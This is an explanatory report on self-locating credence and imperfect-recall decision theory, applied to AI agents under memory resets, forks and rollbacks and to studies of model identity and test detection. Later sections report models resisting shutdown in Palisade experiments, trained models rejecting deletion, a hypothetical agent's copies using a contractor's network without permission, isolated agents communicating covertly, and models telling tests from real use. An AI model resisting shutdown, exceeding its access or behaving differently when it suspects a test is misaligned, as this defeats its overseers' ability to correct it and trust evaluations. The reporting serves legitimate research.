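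The proof assumes that the agent is certain to bet the same way at all points it can't tell apart, that accepting a bet gives no evidence about what the bet is on, and that accepting has no effects beyond the stated payoff. Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should follow the Elga rule and evidential decision theorists the Halpern–Tuttle rule. Bets therefore test a credence rule only in combination with a decision theory.

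### A Dutch book against both kinds of evidential agent

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, found a gap in this result. Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. In Conitzer's example, Beauty always wakes on both days, in rooms of different colours. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

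On Sunday, the bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin lands Grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her another ticket for 24 that pays 33 if that coin landed Opposite.

| Second coin | Sunday's ticket | Tickets on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| Opposite | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Her run of rooms may be white then grey, white then black, or black then white. Each run has exactly one white waking, so both credence rules give each run probability 1/3, and Opposite has probability 2/3. A causal decision theorist values the ticket at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24, or −2, and refuses it.

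An evidential decision theorist reasons that white and black rooms pose the same problem, so if she buys in the white room, she would almost certainly also buy in a black one. She therefore expects to gain 18 rather than 9 if the coin landed Opposite. The expected value of buying is 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4, so she buys and is sure to lose 2 overall.

Conitzer attributes her mistake to a biased sample. Seeing a white room rules out the run with a black room on Monday and a grey one on Tuesday. Buying in a black room loses money only in that run, so she counts the gains from her policy in black rooms but leaves out its losses.

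She could escape the Dutch book by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. That would be hard to maintain for two restarts of one program whose prompts differ by a single colour word. Conitzer notes that the Dutch book works even if she is only 99% confident in the connection.

### What a sure loss proves

*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends a credence of 1/2 against Hitchcock's Dutch book by arguing that causal decision theory doesn't suit the Sleeping Beauty problem. This is consistent with Briggs's results, but Conitzer's Dutch book makes evidential decision theory a less attractive alternative, because an agent who follows that theory can't avoid the sure loss by changing her credences.

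Another reply is that a sure loss need not reveal irrationality. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* describes a set-up in which causal decision theorists can be financially exploited. One of them, paired with another, would have faced an expected loss of $15 if she had refused to open her box. Opening it was therefore reasonable, and the exploitation doesn't show that her values are inconsistent. The same may be true of instances that would do better if they all refused a bet but can't change each other's choices.

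Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, shows that in what he calls additive games, a causal decision theorist who follows the Elga rule always maximizes her expected payout as calculated before the game, while one whose credence in Heads is 1/2 sometimes doesn't. But he doesn't think this necessarily settles the question, since an agent may act strangely for reasons unrelated to its beliefs. In Hitchcock's Dutch book, each purchase adds its own gain or loss to the total, but often the value of one choice depends on what the agent does later.

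### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver is a standard example. A driver's road has two junctions that look the same, X and then Y, and at Y he won't remember passing X. Leaving the road at X is worth 0, leaving at Y is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A program faces the same problem if an operator restores it to the same saved state after it first chooses "continue".

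The driver can't plan to continue at X and leave at Y, because he can't tell them apart. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. But he can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each junction, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. If a restore also resets a program's random-number generator, the program makes the same choice both times and can't get more than 1.

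Now suppose he has adopted the best plan and arrives at a junction. He is certain to reach X and has a 2/3 chance of reaching Y, so the Elga rule weights them 1 to 2/3. His credence is therefore 3/5 that he is at X and 2/5 that he is at Y. A causal decision theorist compares his options as follows.

- **Leave now.** This is worth 0 at X and 4 at Y, so its expected value is 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- **Continue now.** At Y, this is worth 1. At X, it takes him to Y, where his plan is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. The expected value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

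He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. The figure of 8/5 is higher than the 4/3 he expected when he set out because runs that reach Y count twice under the Elga rule, and those runs are worth 2 on average.

Other combinations work less well. Under the Halpern–Tuttle rule with an equal split, his credence in being at X is 2/3. Leaving is then worth 4/3 to a causal decision theorist and continuing is worth 5/3, so he would rather continue for certain. The only plan he would keep is to continue with a probability of about 0.74, which is worth slightly less than 4/3. An evidential decision theorist who follows the Halpern–Tuttle rule chooses 2/3, since he evaluates each plan exactly as he did before setting out. One who uses the Elga weights of 3/5 and 2/5 maximizes

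3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. That plan is worth only 1 at the outset. The two pairs that work are the same ones that Briggs recommends.

### The best plan is stable, but so are worse ones

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proved a general version of the driver result. She assumes that the agent has no memory, so its policy depends only on its present observation, and that the expected number of steps is finite. She weights each situation by how often the agent should expect to be in it, which is SIA applied to moments of decision. If a policy is best as judged from the start, every action it ever takes also maximizes causal expected value under these weights. Piccione and Rubinstein's paper already contains a form of this result.

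The driver's numbers show why it works. Suppose he raises p slightly. At X, continuing is worth 4 − 3p more than leaving, and at Y it is worth 3 less. He visits X once and Y with probability p, so his payoff changes at a rate of

(4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p.

This is the slope of 4p − 3p² and, up to a constant factor, the advantage of continuing that a causal agent calculates with Elga weights. If an action had a positive advantage, taking it more often would raise the expected payoff, so the original policy couldn't have been the best.

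The reverse isn't true. If the driver's payoffs are instead 1 for leaving at X, 0 for leaving at Y and 2 for driving past both, the best plan is to continue at both junctions, which is worth 2. But if he plans to leave at any junction he reaches, then on reaching one he is certain that he is at X. If he continued, he would expect to leave at Y and get 0, so he leaves at X and gets 1. This worse plan is stable because he can't improve on it by changing a single choice.

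Even the worst possible plan is stable in this game. Continuing with probability 1/4 has an expected payoff of 3/4 × 1 + 1/16 × 2, or 0.875, the lowest for any probability. The Elga rule then gives the driver credence 4/5 in X and 1/5 in Y, so leaving and continuing are both worth 4/5. The causal calculation tests only whether the slope of the expected payoff is zero, which can be true at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

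Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer extended this analysis in 2022 to single-player games of imperfect recall, in which the player may forget what it did or knew. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies their two kinds of equilibrium. In the first, which combines CDT with a general form of the Elga rule, the agent expects no gain from changing its action at the current point alone. In the second, which combines EDT with a general form of double halving, it expects no gain from changing its action at every point in the current information set at once, with its choices in other information sets fixed. The best plan the agent could choose at the start is an equilibrium of both kinds.

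The second kind avoids the trap in the changed driver game, because the driver imagines continuing at both junctions and sees that this is worth 2. But it can fail when instances have different information. Suppose instances on machines A and B read their machine labels and each choose left or right. The operator pays 1 if both choose left, 2 if both choose right and nothing if they differ. If both plan to choose left, neither would switch alone. This example has no absent-mindedness, because neither instance passes through the same information set twice.

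*Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) gives another case without absent-mindedness in which choosing the best action at each information set doesn't produce the best plan. It does in A-loss recall games, a class that includes all games of perfect recall. Outside that class, someone who audits a program one decision at a time may find no mistake even though a much better policy exists.

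Self-locating credences can still make a causal decision theorist act more like an agent that chose the best plan in advance. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor always puts $1,000 in one box, but puts $1 million in a second box only if it expects you to leave the $1,000. A causal decision theorist normally takes both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in them. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that you may be a simulation the predictor is running to make its prediction. If you give this a credence of 1/2, then by your estimate leaving the $1,000 has a 1/2 chance of causing the predictor to put in the $1 million. The argument works only if a simulated instance cares about the money the real one gets.

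### Choosing one policy for every instance

An agent can avoid the bad equilibria by choosing a whole policy from the start, as in Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. The agent lists the possible policies, works out the result of each one in every possible run, weights the results by the runs' prior probabilities and picks the policy with the best weighted total. At a junction, the driver continues with probability 2/3, as planned, and needs no credence about where he is.

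Such an agent refuses the second ticket in Hitchcock's, Briggs's and Conitzer's books because buying it at every waking has a negative expected value: ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 for Hitchcock's, −5 for Briggs's, and ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3 for Conitzer's. The agent never has to choose between credences of 1/2 and 1/3, or between causal and evidential reasoning at a waking.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) recommends that AI agents and teams evaluate their choices from the start, because such an agent should judge its actions by their effect on the overall expected payoff. An agent that reasons from its present position must also sometimes form beliefs about being in an information set that its plan never reaches, which amounts to dividing by zero. Reasoning from the start avoids this problem, because choices at such a set have no effect on the payoff.

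With perfect recall, it makes no difference whether an agent commits to a strategy at the start or reconsiders it at each information set. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, note that the two approaches can differ when recall is imperfect. Reconsidering seems more attractive, but they had argued earlier that it raises deep conceptual problems in standard games of imperfect recall. They find that these problems largely disappear if computation reduces the player's payoff, in which case forgetting can be rational. Under natural assumptions, the two approaches then agree again.

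Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory applies policy choice directly to problems about copies. Instances whose decisions are linked, for example because they run the same code on the same input, choose as if one decision settled what all of them do. What they choose depends on how much the agent cares about each instance's outcome.

In the parallel version of Sleeping Beauty, one instance runs after Heads and two run after Tails. Each instance can pay x dollars for a ticket that pays $1 after Tails. If the agent wants to maximize total winnings, it should pay up to 2/3, as it would if it followed the Elga rule and counted only its own ticket. If it wants to maximize average winnings per instance, it should pay only up to 1/2, which looks like following the Halpern–Tuttle rule. With 1,000 instances after Tails, an agent that cares about the total should pay up to 1,000/1,001, or about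 99.9 cents. It then bets like the presumptuous philosopher, but only because it would have 1,000 winning tickets after Tails.

An observer therefore can't work out an agent's credence from the price it pays for a bet without also knowing its aims and decision theory. This fits well with Adlam's view that self-locating credences express aims.

Choosing a policy from the start can also commit an agent to an action that it knows will lose money. Suppose an operator tosses a fair coin. After Heads, he asks the program for $100. After Tails, he gives it $10,000 if he predicts that it would have paid after Heads. Paying is the better policy, with an expected value of $4,950. But an instance that knows the coin landed Heads will certainly lose $100 by paying. A defender of policy choice accepts this loss because the same policy would have gained $10,000 after Tails, while someone who thinks that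 an agent should act on what it now knows will see paying as a mistake.

### When the agent must still predict its experiences

An agent that gives up self-locating credences can still use evidence. In the earlier example with 1,000 thermometers, such an agent, if it adds up all its instances' winnings, should accept odds of up to 99 to 1 on hot weather whenever an instance reads "hot". The Elga rule gives the same limit.

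Choosing a policy doesn't give the agent a probability for its own next experience. The program on machine A, for example, still has no probability for getting a 1 after the copying.

An operator can get a number by treating the forecast as an action and penalizing its squared error. But the best forecast then depends on how much he cares about errors on each machine, just as the duplicates' best bets on their hair colour depended on whose winnings they cared about. The best forecast is 1/2 if he cares equally about errors on both machines, and 0.1 if he cares nine times as much about errors on A.

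This is enough for many programs, because their task is to bring about some result in the world and it doesn't matter which instance does so. But an agent that maximizes its own future reward can't compare policies until it knows which successors' rewards count as its own and how much weight each gets. Orseau's copy-centered value function specifies this by dividing the weight equally among copies.

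## Memory resets, forked sessions and rollbacks of AI agents

Developers of AI agents already offer commands that clear an agent's memory, copy it or return it to an earlier state. These agents run on language models. Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and many sessions can use the same weights at once. A session is a saved conversation containing the user's prompts, the model's replies and the results of any commands the agent has run. The model's context is the part of this text that it reads before each reply. We can treat the context as the agent's local state because it holds everything the agent remembers of the session.

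### What operators do to a session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can start again with an empty context or replace the conversation so far with a summary. If the user later resumes a summarized session, the model gets the summary, any messages that the summary didn't cover, and every message since, but not the summarized messages themselves.

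Operators have good reasons to run agents without perfect recall, because long contexts cost more and can make a model less reliable. Isabella He (2026), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information less accurately as its context grows. In a 100-turn web search test, Anthropic found that editing the context let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have exceeded the space available. It also cut their use of tokens, the units of text a model processes, by 84%.

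A user can also fork a session, which creates a new session with its own ID and a copy of the history, and leaves the original unchanged. But Anthropic warns that a fork doesn't copy the files, so sessions working in the same directory see each other's edits. A session can also move between computers. Anthropic notes that machines that share a store of transcripts can resume each other's sessions. If the agent ran a command on machine A that printed the machine's name, and machine B then resumes the session, the history will still show A's name even though the agent is now running on B.

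If a user resumes one session in two terminals without forking it, messages from both go into the same transcript. An instance that later loads the transcript may remember a conversation that no earlier instance had.

Anthropic lets the user return to an earlier prompt after an error and restore the conversation, the files or both. The agent still remembers the failed attempt if the user restores only the files, but it starts the next attempt without that memory if the user restores the conversation.

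A language model has no clock of its own. It can get the time only from its context, for example if the prompt gives the date or the agent has run a command to look it up.

| Operation | Clock | Perfect recall | Instances that share a local state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context cleared | Only if the new prompt gives the time or the agent looks it up | No, if the sessions before and after count as one agent | Fresh sessions with the same instructions, on any day |
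| Context summarized | Earlier readings survive only if the summary includes them | No, if different histories can lead to the same summary | Those whose summaries and later messages are identical |
| Parallel sessions on the same weights | Whatever each session's own context provides | Yes, until someone cuts the context | Those with identical contexts |
| Session forked | Each branch inherits the last reading, which may be out of date | Yes, if each branch inherits the original's history | All the branches, until their contexts differ |
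| Conversation restored | Back to the earlier reading | No | Every attempt that starts from the restored point |
| Files restored, conversation kept | Unchanged | Yes | No additional ones |

Branches of a fork usually stop sharing a local state soon after they start to write, because most models choose each word partly at random. Their text and memories then differ, but the text doesn't show which branch wrote it.

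### A session that may have been forked

Suppose an operator saves a session and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he runs one branch from the saved transcript, and if it lands tails, he runs three. He numbers the branches from 1, and the transcript describes the whole plan. The calculations for this example and the next are this report's own applications of Halpern's two formulas, not published results.

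When a branch starts, its information set has one Heads point and three Tails points. The Halpern–Tuttle rule with an equal split gives probability 1/2 to the Heads branch and 1/6 to each Tails branch. The Elga rule gives 1/4 to each of the four branches.

| Credence in Heads | Halpern–Tuttle rule, equal split | Elga rule |
|---|---|---|
| When the branch starts | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The same credences, conditional on "I am branch 1" | 3/4 | 1/2 |
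| After reading "branch 1", with the rule applied again | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An agent that stores its credences and conditionalizes on the label gets (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4. If it instead applies the Halpern–Tuttle rule to its new information set, which contains one point on each run, it gets 1/2. Anyone programming an agent to follow this rule therefore has to specify which calculation it should do when it reads a label.

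The drawbacks are the same as in the parallel version of Sleeping Beauty. Under the first calculation, the agent is 3/4 confident of Heads after reading a label that some branch was certain to get. Under the second, its expected credence in Heads after reading a label is 1/3, down from 1/2. Under the Elga rule, its credence also drops predictably, but earlier, when the branch starts.

The difference between the rules may not last long in practice, because the words a branch writes act like the random labels in Neal's approach. Suppose the first word each branch writes is equally likely to be "Yes" or "No". The chance that at least one branch writes "Yes" is 1/2 after Heads and 7/8 after Tails, and the same is true of "No". Once a branch has written either word, the Halpern–Tuttle rule gives Heads a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 7/8), or about 0.36. After a page of text, the probability is about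 1/4, which is what the Elga rule gives from the start.

The Halpern–Tuttle rule therefore comes to agree with the Elga rule only through a predictable shift. If the operator makes the model always choose the most likely word, the branches write the same text and the two rules still disagree.

### A step that is retried until it succeeds

Suppose each attempt at one step of a task succeeds with probability 0.2. After each failure, a script restores the conversation and the files to their state before the step, so every attempt starts from the same local state. The agent keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. At the start of an attempt, how confident should the agent be that this attempt will succeed?

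There is one run for each possible number of attempts. The run with k attempts has probability 0.2 × 0.8^(k−1). It has k points in the information set, and only the last is a success.

- **Elga rule:** each run contributes one success, and the average run has five attempts. The credence is 1/5, or 0.2.
- **Halpern–Tuttle rule with an equal split:** the successful attempt gets 1/k of its run's probability. The credence is the sum of 0.2 × 0.8^(k−1)/k over all k, which is 0.25 × ln 5, or about 0.40.

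The second figure is higher because short runs contain a larger share of successes. When the first attempt succeeds, the run's whole probability goes to a successful attempt. Halpern and Tuttle's original rule doesn't divide a run's probability among its points, so it assigns no probability to "this attempt will succeed".

Halpern assumes a finite number of runs, whereas this example has infinitely many, but this hardly affects the result. If the script is limited to ten attempts, the Elga rule still gives exactly 0.2 and the Halpern–Tuttle rule gives about 0.39. With a limit of three, they give 0.2 and about 0.32.

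As in the Sleeping Beauty problem, an operator could get two different success rates from the same logs. About 20% of all attempts succeed, but if he picks a step at random and then picks one of its attempts at random, he will pick a success about 40% of the time.

But 0.40 is hard to defend as a forecast. Suppose the agent can read a counter that shows the attempt number. Whatever number it reads, each run consistent with that number has one point in the agent's information set, so both rules give 0.2. An agent with credence 0.40 therefore knows that any reading would halve that credence. As in the fork, conditionalizing gives a different answer. The credence in success conditional on "this is the first attempt" is about 0.50, although every first attempt has a 0.2 chance of succeeding.

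The error can also affect decisions. Suppose each attempt costs $1, a success is worth $4, and the agent can stop at any attempt. If the agent uses causal decision theory and plans to keep trying, the Halpern–Tuttle rule implies that it will need three attempts on average, including the present one, so continuing seems to gain $1. The true average is five at every attempt, because failures don't make success more likely, so continuing loses $1. The Elga rule gives the right figure, so a causal decision theorist who follows it stops. An evidential decision theorist who follows the Halpern–Tuttle rule also stops, because it evaluates the policy of always trying, which loses $1 on average. Briggs recommends both of these combinations.

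The agent's memory can mislead it much more than either rule. After ten steps of this kind, its transcript shows ten successes and no failures, because the script has erased the failures, about 40 on average. If the agent treated this as an ordinary record and applied Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, it would estimate an 11/12 chance of success. AIXI makes a similar mistake when it never learns to expect deletion. An agent that knows about the script should ignore the ten successes when it estimates its ability, because it would have the same record whatever its success rate.

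Hard steps also make up a larger share of attempts because they are retried more often. Suppose the agent thinks the present step is equally likely to be hard, with a 0.2 chance of success per attempt, or easy, with a 0.8 chance. A hard step takes five attempts on average and an easy one takes 1.25. Under the Elga rule, the agent has credence 0.8 that the step is hard and 0.32 that this attempt will succeed. Under the Halpern–Tuttle rule, its credence that the step is hard stays at 1/2, and its credence that this attempt will succeed is about 0.65. Over equal numbers of hard and easy steps, about 32% of all attempts will succeed.

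### Which unit is the agent

Both examples assumed that the branches or attempts were instances of one agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs* (2026), examine how the law should decide whether instances are one agent or several. They imagine a Claude agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. An investigator would need to know whether the eighteen Claudes are one agent or eighteen before holding any of them responsible.

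Arbel and colleagues would draw the boundary of an agent around processes that pursue a coherent set of goals, because a penalty deters an agent only if it interferes with that agent's goals. They compare two pairs of twins. In the first pair, Betty doesn't care about Anna, so punishing Anna for Betty's actions won't deter Betty. In the second, each twin is equally happy whichever of them succeeds, so the law must treat them as a single agent and punish both. By this standard, an agent could be a model, a single session or a large group of sessions.

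This may be a sensible boundary for liability, but an instance can't use it to work out which other instances it might be. Two branches can pursue the same goal after their memories have diverged, and each may know which branch it is. The boundary is also hard to apply to copies with goals about themselves. As Arbel and colleagues point out, a model may want to be the one that helps the user, not merely want the user to get help. Two branches would describe this goal in the same words, but one could achieve it while the other failed. We can't decide whether their goals are the same without already knowing whether "I" refers to one agent or two.

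For the possibly forked session, there are several candidates:

- **The weights.** Every session on the model is part of the same agent. A fork adds another session, and deleting one doesn't end the agent.
- **The session.** The agent continues when another machine resumes its transcript. A fork has its own session ID, so it counts as a new agent that remembers the original's past.
- **The branch.** The agent is one line of history. Each failed attempt before a rollback is a separate line that ends there.
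- **The persona.** The agent is a character with stable goals and habits. It may continue even if the operator resumes the transcript on a different model.

The Elga and Halpern–Tuttle rules give the same answers for the weights and the persona, provided the modeller puts every branch with the same context in one information set. Unrelated sessions don't affect either rule's answers because their contexts are different. But if the modeller gives each branch its own information set, and so wrongly treats branch 1 as knowing its label, both rules assign Heads a probability of 1/2.

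The choice has a larger effect under SSA if it also determines the reference class. A branch that hasn't read its label should assign Heads a probability of 1/2 if the class contains only branches of the saved session, but about 0.25 if it contains every session on the same weights, including 1,000 unrelated ones.

The boundary also affects what an agent should infer from its memory. If the operator resumes a transcript on a different model, the past successes it records came from the old weights, so they may be poor evidence of how well the new weights will do.

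Ending a session shuts down an agent only if the agent is the session or something that depends on it. Arbel and colleagues note that Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because of the risk that models will try to avoid shutdown. They argue that this promise will work as intended only if what Anthropic preserves shares the agent's goals.

Arbel and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Palisade Research told models that the computer hosted "the only copy of you" and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Models that already resisted shutdown then resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies. But the instruction ruled out both other copies and any later run, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

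### Records that remove the uncertainty

An operator can often settle these questions by giving the agent one more fact. For parallel branches, a label is more useful than a clock. The operator must add the label after the fork, because every branch inherits whatever is already in the transcript. If the saved conversation contains the original's session ID, all the branches will inherit that ID. A new ID, like the generation number of a cloned machine, helps only if there is also a list matching IDs to branches.

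The legal proposal in *How to Count AIs* would provide such labels as a by-product. *How to Count AIs* suggests that a managing AI could give each instance a digital token with limited powers. One token might let an instance inspect network settings, and another might let an instance spend up to $100. An instance that can read its token can learn its role from it, but not how many other instances exist.

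For retries, the agent needs a counter that the rollback doesn't reset. It could keep the counter in a memory directory, which Anthropic says the operator's application stores outside the conversation. The operator must leave that directory unchanged when restoring the session, and the agent must read it before making its forecast.

A counter kept in an ordinary file may or may not survive a rollback. When Anthropic's software restores files, it undoes changes made with the agent's editing tools but usually not those made with shell commands. A counter that the agent updates with an editing tool could therefore return to its old value after every failure, while one changed only by shell commands would survive. A counter built into the session may also be unreliable across restarts. When a user resumes a Claude Code session with an unfinished goal, the goal's turn count and timer reset to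 zero.

A clock can replace the counter if the agent knows when the first attempt began and how long each attempt takes. If the saved conversation ends at 14:00 and each attempt takes ten minutes, an agent that reads 14:20 at the start of an attempt can work out that this is the third. If attempts vary in length, the agent can only roughly estimate which attempt it is on.

Leftover file changes can also be evidence of a rollback. If the user restores the conversation but keeps the files, the agent may find edits it doesn't remember making. These may come from an erased attempt, another branch in the same directory, or the user, so the agent shouldn't treat them as proof of a rollback unless it can trace who made them.

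An agent has to allow for communication between instances even when the operator has tried to separate them. In an August 2026 investigation for METR, which evaluates AI models, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through a shared message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI*).

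## How language models answer questions about which instance they are

A label or a counter helps an agent only if the model that runs it uses the information correctly. Given a problem like Sleeping Beauty, a model could recite that philosophers defend 1/2 and 1/3, because that debate is in its training text. It could also report a credence about its own situation, or act on one, for example by buying a ticket at one price and refusing it at another. A model that does one of these well may not do the others well.

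### Which self a model prefers

Raymond Douglas, Jan Kulveit and colleagues studied how models describe themselves in *The Artificial Self* (2026). The forum post *Models differ in identity propensities* describes two of the experiments. Each model got a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that described what the model was, then rated several other descriptions as possible replacements.

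In the first experiment, 15 models from six companies rated descriptions of themselves from −2 to +2. The description that identified the model with its weights averaged 0.59, and the one that identified it with its character averaged 0.58. Adding contradictions to the weights description lowered its average to −1.72. Rewording the original weights description without changing its meaning had little effect. The average was 0.58, and 14 of the 15 models rated the original and reworded versions within 0.12 of each other.

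In the second experiment, 13 models used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate six ways of defining the self: the current conversation, the weights, all running instances together, the model family, the character, and the model with its tools and memory. When the system prompt gave only a name and the words "an AI assistant", 11 of the 13 rated the character highest. Their ratings otherwise differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the model family 4.4 and the weights 2.6, while Grok 4.1 gave the character 4.82 and the current conversation 1.18.

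The prompt mattered about as much as these preferences. Models whose prompt assigned them one of the six identities gave that identity an average rating between 4.49 and 4.96, and usually preferred it to the alternatives. Models with the minimal prompt found the current conversation the least attractive identity, but models assigned that identity rated it 4.95. GPT-5.2 was an exception. When its prompt identified it with all running instances together, it never chose that identity as its favourite.

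A high rating doesn't show that a model has a consistent view of itself. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* extends the experiment to contradictory versions of all six identities, with five models and 4,200 trials. One prompt included both solidarity with other instances and a description of them as strangers. In 36 of 48 set-ups, models gave the contradictory identity in their prompt the highest average rating. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 account for most of this result, since they preferred their assigned identity in every set-up. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions but sometimes explained them away.

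The person talking to the model can also affect its answers. Douglas and colleagues found that a model's description of its own nature can shift with the other person's assumptions, even if the conversation isn't about AI identity. *User awareness in frontier models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 treated some users differently based on who they were, but their written reasoning showed explicit awareness of the user or of a test less than 2% of the time. A model's reports can therefore leave out information that affects its behaviour.

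None of these ratings is a self-locating credence. A model may rate the view of itself as a character highly without assigning any probability to running on machine A rather than machine B.

### Whether an identical copy is "me"

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open-weight models about a separately running deployment with the same parameters, memories, objective and preferences. They asked each model whether that deployment was the model itself or a different individual. The models identified the copy as themselves in fewer than 1% of responses.

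Hao and Ho then trained five versions of each model, each on 1,200 short dialogues. Each version learned a different meaning of "I", but the dialogues contained no preferences or intentions. The table averages results across the five models. The last three columns show how often the models approved a plan to replace or copy their deployment.

| Meaning of "I" | Copy is "me" | Replace with identical copy | Replace with unrelated model | Make a copy |
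|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

In the first column of figures, models in the "weights" group call the copy "me", but this mostly repeats a definition, since they had learned that anything with the same parameters is them. The figures for replacement are more informative, because the dialogues never covered whether to accept it. The same group rejected a plan to delete every copy of their parameters 45 percentage points more often than the original models did, but usually accepted deletion when an identical deployment would remain.

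The questions were hypothetical, and no model had tools or could copy anything. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. One of the original models, gpt-oss-120b, reached a decision in only 20 of 64 responses to each replacement question, so its contribution to the averages in the first row is uncertain.

The experiment also doesn't test self-location. The question calls one deployment "your current deployment" and the other "another deployment", but doesn't offer two places where the model might be. To measure a credence, the experimenters would have to tell both deployments that one is on machine A and the other on machine B, then ask each how likely it is to be on A. A model could reasonably answer 1/2 whether or not it considers the other deployment to be itself.

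### Telling a test from real use

Other studies test whether a model can recognize its situation. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, contains over 12,000 questions in 16 tasks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *SAD* page. In one task, a model has to say whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. *Revising Stages-Oversight* reports that this task uses 200 real user prompts and 200 benchmark questions. Most models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did no better than chance.

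The wording of the question partly caused the poor results. GPT-4o mini often seemed to misunderstand it. Also, "yes" always meant "test", so a model's general tendency to say yes or no could affect its score. When the question was more direct and the order of the options varied, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did better than chance.

*Revising Stages-Oversight* also tests whether models act on the distinction between tests and real use. In one version, the instructions tell a model to answer in one language if the prompt comes from a test and in another if it comes from real use. A control replaces this condition with a coin toss, to measure how often the model would choose each language anyway. GPT-4o could classify the prompts but didn't beat its control result. Claude 3 Sonnet beat its control result, although its explicit classifications were no better than chance. Of the models tested,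 only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well throughout. According to the post, the instructions may not have elicited the OpenAI models' full ability.

More recent models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. A model's AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

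The wording of the questions still mattered. Using one fixed set for every model, instead of the set that worked best for each, lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. The scores also depended on which model had written the replies in a transcript. In a separate experiment that used only transcripts from real use, this factor explained about 11% of the variation in scores. A model may therefore be responding partly to writing style.

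The score counts answers to differently worded questions, so it isn't a credence either. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the transcripts and would stay the same if every score were halved. In the experiment with real transcripts, the average score was about 0.5, although none of the transcripts came from a test.

### When the input is the same either way

"Am I being tested or deployed?" is a self-locating question when the same world contains both kinds of instance and they get the same input. Suppose a developer runs a prompt 10 times as a test, and users send the same prompt 990 times. All 1,000 instances have the same local state, so an instance that divides its credence equally among them assigns 0.01 to being tested.

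If a tested instance and a deployed instance receive the same text, a model can't do better than chance at telling which one it is, however skilled it is at classification. Its scores have the same distribution in both situations, so the expected AUROC is exactly 0.5. A model that reliably does better must be getting different inputs in the two situations, so a correct answer may show only that it can tell two kinds of text apart.

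Inputs that differ between instances, such as machine labels, can be good evidence about where an instance is. But the instance also has to consider how common tests are. Suppose 1,000 instances are being tested and 99,000 are deployed, and some feature appears in the inputs of 80% of the tested instances and 20% of the deployed ones. Then 800 tested instances and 19,800 deployed ones see the feature, so an instance that sees it should have a credence of 800/20,600, or about 0.04, that it is being tested.

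In a benchmark with equal numbers of each kind, the same feature would justify a credence of 0.8. A model that answers "test" whenever it sees the feature would be right for 80% of the benchmark items that have it, but wrong for 96% of the model's actual instances that see it. Neither the Situational Awareness Dataset's task nor *EvalDetectBench* measures whether a model allows for this difference. The questions in both also concern a prompt or transcript that the experimenter supplies, which is easier to treat as someone else's conversation than as evidence about one's own current situation.

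### A test of credences and choices

No published experiment appears to give language models a Sleeping Beauty, duplication or imperfect-recall problem and compare their stated credences with their choices. The literature is new and scattered, so one may exist.

A model's choice in Newcomb's problem isn't enough to show why it made that choice. A model that leaves the $1,000 may be reasoning evidentially, or it may be reasoning causally while giving some credence to being the predictor's simulation, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggested. It may also just be repeating a familiar answer.

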